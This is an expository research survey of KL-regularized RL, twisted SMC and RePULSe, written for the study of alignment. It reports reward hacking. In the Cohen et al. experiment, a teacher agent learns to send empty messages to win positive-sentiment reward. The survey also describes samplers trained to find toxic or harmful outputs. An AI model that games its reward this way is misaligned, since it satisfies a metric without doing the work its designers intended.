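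Brekelmans and colleagues trace this to a constant, (1/β) log n, where n is the number of actions. The entropy bonus equals log n minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy, so both versions of the objective have the same optimal policy, but the entropy version's score is higher by that constant. In the two-action example at β = 1, this raises the floor from 0.961 to 1.654, which is more than the reward for either action. An adversary held to that floor can only raise rewards. If it raises both equally, each must go up by at least 0.693 at β = 1 but only 0.069 at β = 10, so stronger regularization shrinks the set.

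With the reference policy in the budget, the unchanged reward is always allowed, and the set of allowed rewards grows with stronger regularization. If the adversary raises action 2 by 0.3, it can cut action 1 by 0.23 at β = 1 and by 0.067 at β = 10. Both calculations are correct for their own floors, but the KL version is more useful because the original reward can meet its floor. Protection against a wider set of rewards comes with a lower floor, 0.961 at β = 1 compared with 1.036 at β = 10.

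The DeepMind paper's main contributions were therefore an explicit robust set for KL and α-divergence penalties, a unified account of the earlier results, and a resolution of this dispute. Later researchers have continued this work. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the adversary for a bonus that encourages visiting varied states, and *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the duality to rewards with added shaping terms.

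### When the reference policy is only a prediction

For language models, the reference policy usually comes from a model trained to predict human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a KL penalty toward such a model can fail to restrain a capable agent, even if the people the model predicts would never behave badly.

Part of the problem is that the KL divergence is asymmetric. Training the predictor keeps KL(human‖predictor) small, and regularization keeps KL(agent‖predictor) small, but neither limits KL(agent‖human). If people never take some action and the predictor gives it a probability of 1%, an agent that takes it every time has a KL(agent‖predictor) of only log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), while KL(agent‖human) is infinite.

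Their main theorem concerns how an ideal Bayesian predictor of human behavior handles new situations. The predictor weighs every computable hypothesis about that behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximizing reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the switch adds little to the program's length. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two hypotheses, so the predictor must still assign some probability to the switch. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, that probability is about one in a million, and adopting the reward-maximizing behavior adds about 14 nats to the agent's KL divergence from the predictor. This total doesn't grow with how long the agent then acts. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple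 events that have never happened before keep occurring.

In their experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. The team capped the agent's total KL divergence from that policy at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

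With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5 each. The agent used most of its nats early, because after a few empty turns Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent sent empty messages only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the unmodified model's teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7%.

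Under a cap of 10 nats, an agent can always produce a behavior that originally had a probability of 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,026 real conversations would include a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the model. The evidence is limited because the team trained seven agents and discarded one that had learned too little, and because the theorem's ideal predictor is impossible to compute. But the experiment does show that a one-time increase in divergence from the model can produce a lasting change in behavior.

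The two results do not conflict. Suppose the reward misses a hidden cost L of some harmful behavior, is right about everything else, and the reference policy does the harmful thing with probability p. Then

B = 1 − p + p exp(βL).

At β = 1 and p = one in a million, a hidden cost of 10 lowers the floor by only 0.02, but a hidden cost of 20 lowers it by 6.2. If p is exactly zero, no hidden cost lowers the floor. p might be zero for trusted people, but the theorem shows that it cannot be relied on to be zero for an ideal predictor of them in a new situation. The DeepMind guarantee still holds in that case, but the floor may be too low to be useful.

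Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference policy, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any hypothesis that remains plausible. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent asks a person for help. If one of the plausible hypotheses describes the person correctly, the agent is guaranteed to be at least as close to the person's policy as it is to the reference policy. Nobody yet knows how to compute this reference policy efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead changes the agent's beliefs about reward. Its agent considers a very large negative reward possible, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a run of high rewards, the agent becomes wary of novel schemes.

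### KL penalties with faulty rewards

Zhao and colleagues, including Brekelmans, write that one common reason to use a KL penalty is to mitigate reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. Recent experiments give mixed support for this use.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the least encouraging result. The paper trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a weaker judge and evaluated it with a stronger one. Reward hacking was similar with no penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. These weights correspond to β between 10 and 1,000, so the penalties may have been too weak, although that depends on the scale of the rewards.

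The formula for the optimal policy suggests another reason. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, only their rewards determine which one the optimal policy favors. In the two-action example, if the true rewards are the other way round, 0.8 for action 1 and 1.1 for action 2, the policy trained at β = 1 earns 0.928, less than the 0.95 the reference policy would have earned.

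A stronger penalty can also hurt. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had already pushed reward hacking below the original model's level. Raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 removed this improvement and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Among the answers that the grader accepts, the penalty pulls the model back toward its original mix of genuine solutions and hacks. This helps only when that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

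None of these penalties uses information about where the reward is likely to be wrong. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), on reinforcement learning from human feedback, builds that information into an explicit adversary. For each reply, the adversary shifts probability toward lower rewards, subject to a KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, a reply whose reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 has an effective reward of 0.57, while a reply certain to earn 1 stays at 1. The adversary's strength is set separately from the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference.

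## Language models at the Vector Institute: sampling rare outputs and training against them

A language model chooses its tokens one at a time, but many conditions, such as reaching a correct answer, apply to the finished text. Brekelmans's two main papers on language models at Vector address this problem. The first, from 2024, presents a method for sampling texts that meet a condition even when the model rarely produces them. The second, from 2025, presents a way to use such samples to train a model to produce fewer bad outputs. Stephen Zhao was joint first author with Brekelmans on the first paper and led the second.

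Suppose a model starts a text with token A 90% of the time and with token B 10% of the time. The finished text meets the condition with probability 0.01 if it starts with A and 0.5 if it starts with B. The overall probability of meeting the condition is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. Among the texts that meet it, 85% (0.05/0.059) start with B. A sampler designed to produce only those texts should therefore start with B 85% of the time, but this figure can't be calculated from the first token's probabilities alone.

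### Twist functions

A twist function supplies the missing information by giving each partial text a number that estimates how well the text will end. Ideally, the number would be 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B, but only the ratio matters, so 1 and 50 would work equally well. When the target comes from a reward, the ideal twist is exp(β × soft value).

SMC can use the twists as weights. Of 100 first tokens drawn from the model, about 90 are A, with a total weight of 0.9, and 10 are B, with a total weight of 5. Resampling then leaves about 15 copies of A and 85 of B, which matches their shares among successful texts. The sampler can also build the twists into its proposal by multiplying each token's probability by its twist and renormalizing. It then picks B 85% of the time, before any resampling. In the 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues prove that this proposal minimizes the variance of the next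 weight. In the example, the weight after the first token is 0.059 whichever token is picked, so resampling isn't needed at that step. Always picking the token with the higher twist would miss the 15% of successful texts that start with A.

The estimate of the normalizing constant is unbiased even when the twists are wrong. Suppose the twists are 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B. The sampler picks A 64.3% of the time, and the first weight is 0.07. The final weight divides the true score (1 for success, 0 for failure) by the earlier twist, so it averages 0.2 after A and 2 after B. The estimate therefore averages 0.07 × (0.643 × 0.2 + 0.357 × 2) = 0.059, which is the correct value.

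Statisticians had used twisted SMC for other sequential models. In 2023, Lew and colleagues applied SMC to language models, using information from at most a few tokens ahead. Zhao and colleagues learned the twists using only a score for the complete text, and found a way to measure how accurate the resulting samples were. Their paper won one of ten best-paper awards at ICML 2024, which accepted 2,610 of more than 9,400 submissions, according to Morris (2024), in *ICML 2024 Highlights*.

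### Contrastive twist learning

In practice, a neural network has to learn the twists. The paper's new training method, contrastive twist learning, compares the true target distribution over partial texts of each length with the model's own distribution multiplied by the current twists. Training minimizes the KL divergence with the target as the first argument, the mass-covering direction. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction so that errors early in a text would be less likely to eliminate openings that could still end well.

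Each update raises the twists of partial texts drawn from the target and lowers those of partial texts drawn from the current approximation. If both twists in the example start at 1, the approximation picks B 10% of the time and the target picks it 85% of the time, so the updates raise B's log twist and lower A's. The increases and decreases cancel once B's twist is 50 times A's.

Samples from the target are hard to get, which is the problem the twists are meant to solve. Exact samples are sometimes available, for example by generating texts from the model and keeping those that meet the condition, if enough do. Otherwise, the method draws complete texts with its current twists and weights them by their true scores. Cutting a sample short at any length gives a training example for that length.

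### Measuring the samples with two bounds

SMC's estimate of the normalizing constant is right on average. Because the logarithm is concave, the average log of the estimate is a lower bound on the true log constant. Zhao and colleagues get an upper bound by placing one exact sample from the target distribution among the sampler's partial texts and guaranteeing that a copy survives every resampling. This extends to SMC the approach of Brekelmans's 2022 paper on mutual information.

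In the example, the true log constant is log 0.059, or −2.83. One known success and nine ordinary draws from the model give an average upper bound of −1.97. Ten ordinary draws give a lower bound of minus infinity, because some runs contain no success. With perfect twists, both bounds are −2.83. The gap between the bounds limits the sum of the two KL divergences between the sampler's output and the target, so a small gap shows that the output is close to the target.

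The log constant can also be used to evaluate a fine-tuned model. For a model q and a target σ whose unnormalized score is σ̃ and whose normalizing constant is Z,

KL(q‖σ) = E_q[log(q(x)/σ̃(x))] + log Z

KL(σ‖q) = E_σ[log(σ̃(x)/q(x))] − log Z,

where E_q and E_σ are averages over samples from q and σ. The second divergence can expose a model that neglects some kinds of good output, though calculating it requires samples from the target.

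### The 2024 experiments

The first test used TinyStories, a small model that writes children's stories. The target was stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by sampling from the model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling with the model as its proposal generally found none. Adding resampling with learned twists eventually brought the two bounds close together. Building the twists into the proposal brought them close with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and further resampling then made little difference.

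Zhao and colleagues next compared proposals on three tasks, this time without resampling. For toxic stories, the target multiplied each story's probability by the classifier's probability that it was toxic. For reviews, GPT-2 Medium continued the words "I bought this", and the target favored one-star reviews. For infilling, TinyStories had to write 15 tokens that led into a given 10-token continuation. Each cell in the table gives KL(proposal ‖ target) followed by KL(target ‖ proposal), and lower values are better.

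| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| Twists from soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
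| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

The first four methods learn twists. Soft Q-learning makes each twist consistent with the twists one token later, SIXO learns to distinguish target texts from ordinary ones, and FUDGE predicts whether ordinary continuations will meet the condition. The last two methods train the proposal directly. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, minimizes the first divergence, and distributional policy gradient minimizes the second.

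Contrastive twist learning was clearly best on reviews. On toxic stories, PPO did best on the divergence it minimizes, and contrastive twist learning narrowly beat distributional policy gradient on the other divergence. Distributional policy gradient did much better than the other methods on infilling, where exact target samples were available for training. Zhao and colleagues suggest using distributional policy gradient in such cases and contrastive twist learning when the target samples are approximate. The models were small even in 2024, so the results are better evidence of how these methods compare than of how well they work on current systems.

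### What later work did with twists

Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied the method to models of 7 billion parameters. They used the language model itself as the proposal and resampled after each reasoning step instead of each token. They showed that with this proposal, the square root of the success probability is a better twist. In the A and B example, this reduces B's advantage from 50 to about 7. The sampler then keeps more texts that start with A, so its estimate depends less on a few very rare successes. On two math benchmarks, the method consistently improved both the solutions and the choice of a final answer.

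Contrastive twist learning works less well when good examples are very rare. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, returned to toxic stories but raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power. Rejection sampling then accepted 0.06% of stories, compared with 0.99% for the original target. They fine-tuned the language model on the sampler's outputs and then learned new twists, adjusting the scores to keep the target the same. Two rounds reduced the KL divergence from the target to the proposal from 7.97 to 7.02. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round, and the proposal was still far from the target.

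A twist can also lower the reward even when it predicts its target well. *LatticeSMC* (2026) tested a twist that explained 90% of the variation in its prediction target across prompts. With 32 partial sequences, resampling with this twist lowered the reward by 0.05 on a 4-million-parameter model and by 0.02 on a 38-million-parameter one, compared with the same sampler without the learned twist. Resampling compares partial sequences for the same prompt, so it gains nothing from a twist that mainly predicts which prompts are easy. The large errors that remained distorted the weights.

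Other researchers have extended twists to diffusion models that generate text or other discrete sequences. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), a small network attached to the main model calculates the twist in less than 5% of the main model's running time. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) uses twists to enforce constraints in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens.

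### RePULSe: training against rare bad outputs

Zhao and colleagues noted in 2024 that changing a sign could turn a sampler for harmless text into one for harmful text. Their 2025 method, RePULSe, puts this to constructive use by training one model to find bad outputs so that another can learn to avoid them. Zhao, Brekelmans, Aidan Li and Roger Grosse presented it at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

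Ordinary reinforcement learning draws outputs from the current model and adjusts their probabilities according to their rewards. It directly lowers the probability of a bad output only if it draws that output. If one output in a million is bad, a run of 100,000 samples has about a 10% chance of including a bad one, but a model deployed for a billion queries would produce about a thousand bad outputs. Penalizing low rewards more heavily can help, but Zhao and colleagues note that this usually worsens average performance.

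RePULSe looks for bad outputs by sampling from a target proportional to

p(x) exp(−β r(x)),

where p is the model in training and r is the reward. This has the same form as the optimal regularized policy, but the reward has a minus sign and the current model takes the place of the reference policy. Suppose one output in a thousand has a reward of −5 and all the others have a reward of 2. At β = 1, bad outputs make up 52% of the target. The target changes as the model learns, so training concentrates on the bad outputs that the model is still relatively likely to produce. They also become rarer in the target as the model improves. If only one output in a million were bad, the same β would give them 0.11% of the target, still about 1,100 times their share in the model.

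A second language model learns to act as the proposal for this target, using a cheaper version of contrastive twist learning. The mass-covering direction is important here because a proposal that found only one kind of bad output would leave the others alone. Importance weights correct the remaining mismatch. The model in training then minimizes a loss with two parts:

−(average reward under p) + α × (average of log p(x) over the bad-output target).

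The first part is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second lowers the probability of the bad outputs that the proposal generated, with the target held fixed during each update. The constant α sets the second part's strength, and α = 0 leaves only ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the two-token toy experiment, the team trained the small model DistilGPT2 on the single prompt "This man is a". A reply counted as bad if it contained a token from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the total probability of bad replies quickly at first, then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

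The larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some ordinary and some written to provoke bad replies. A reward model's score determined which replies were bad.

| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Parameters | 135 million | 1 billion |
| Longest reply | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
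| Reward below which a reply is bad | −5 | −7 |
| Weight of the KL penalty (1/β) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Training runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |
| Test replies per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward, after the KL penalty, and the rate of bad replies. In the smaller setting, the improvement was at the lower rates of bad replies. The comparison included PPO and a simpler reinforcement learning method, the second of which was run with and without extra penalties for low rewards. It also included a version of RePULSe that used the trained model as its own proposal, which helps to separate the benefit of the learned proposal from the benefit of the extra loss. The team calculated 95% confidence intervals for both measures by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the results of the training runs) because rates close to zero do not follow a bell curve.

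These tests can't confirm that a failure is as rare as one in a million. Even if a run in the larger setting produced no bad replies in 10,000 attempts, the true rate of bad replies could be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The team also tried prompts optimized to provoke bad replies. These prompts appeared to succeed less often against models trained with RePULSe, but the test covered only ten of them.

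Each RePULSe update needs one set of samples from the model and another from the proposal, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary training update. To allow for this, the main comparison gave every method the same number of samples, which meant RePULSe made half as many updates. RePULSe did well partly because the strong KL penalties brought training close to its end point. With weaker penalties, RePULSe after two passes through the data could beat ordinary methods after two passes, but it was far behind those methods after four, which use about as many samples as two passes of RePULSe. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to do better than ordinary methods with enough computation, but they have not shown this at scale.

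A more basic limit is that the same reward model guides the training and is used to identify bad replies in the test. If it gives a harmful reply a high score, RePULSe won't train the proposal to find that reply, and the test won't count it as a failure. Better starting models may produce too few bad outputs for the proposal to learn from. A capable proposal would also be dangerous if it leaked, because it is trained to produce harmful text.

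### One framework for language and diffusion models

Brekelmans's blog post, *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, connects this work with his research on diffusion. It treats both kinds of model as processes that move from state to state and receive a score only at the end. The state is the text so far in a language model, and an image or molecule that still contains noise in a diffusion model. The soft value carries information from the end back to earlier steps. In the post's notation, the twist is the exponential of the soft value, and the twist at each step is the average of its possible values at the next step. The same calculation gave 0.059 from 0.01 and 0.5.

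Because a diffusion model has no list of next tokens to reweight, the sampler adds a push in the direction in which the soft value rises fastest, multiplied by the variance of the noise. The two bell curves from the section on paths give a simple case. Suppose a particle starts at 0 and moves at random, so that its position at time 1 follows the standard bell curve. If the goal is to move that curve four units to the right, the soft value at position x and time t is 4x − 8t. Its slope in x is 4 everywhere, so the best guidance is a steady push to the right at speed 4.

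Guidance alone samples from the target when the soft values are exact, and SMC weights can correct the result when they are approximate, as in Feynman-Kac Correctors. Much of the post therefore covers ways to learn soft values and policies, grouped by the quantity they minimize. Two groups minimize the KL divergence, one in each direction. A third group, path consistency methods, penalizes violations of an equation that must hold at the optimum, and can train on samples from any source.

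Diffusion models can also be steered without extra training by applying the reward to the model's current guess at the finished image. Brekelmans warns that this shortcut can be crude even in simple cases. If a noisy state is equally likely to end at −1 or 1, and both meet the condition, the model's guess is their average, 0, which may not meet it.

*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same target and soft value. This tutorial is mainly a practical guide to steering diffusion models without retraining them, with protein design as the running application and one section on language models. It separates methods that need the reward's gradient from those that don't, which matters in molecular design because many rewards there come from physics simulations with no usable gradient. Brekelmans gives language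 and diffusion models equal weight and pays more attention to training. Sergey Levine, who co-wrote the tutorial, also wrote the 2018 tutorial on reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference whose presentation the post refines.

The two also differ in what counts as a good result. Uehara and colleagues include beam search, which keeps the partial designs with the highest estimated values and gets higher rewards as the search widens. In the example at the start of this section, a narrow beam search would keep B and discard every success that begins with A. That matters little to someone who needs one protein that works well, but much more when the aim is to estimate how often a model fails or to find all the ways it fails.
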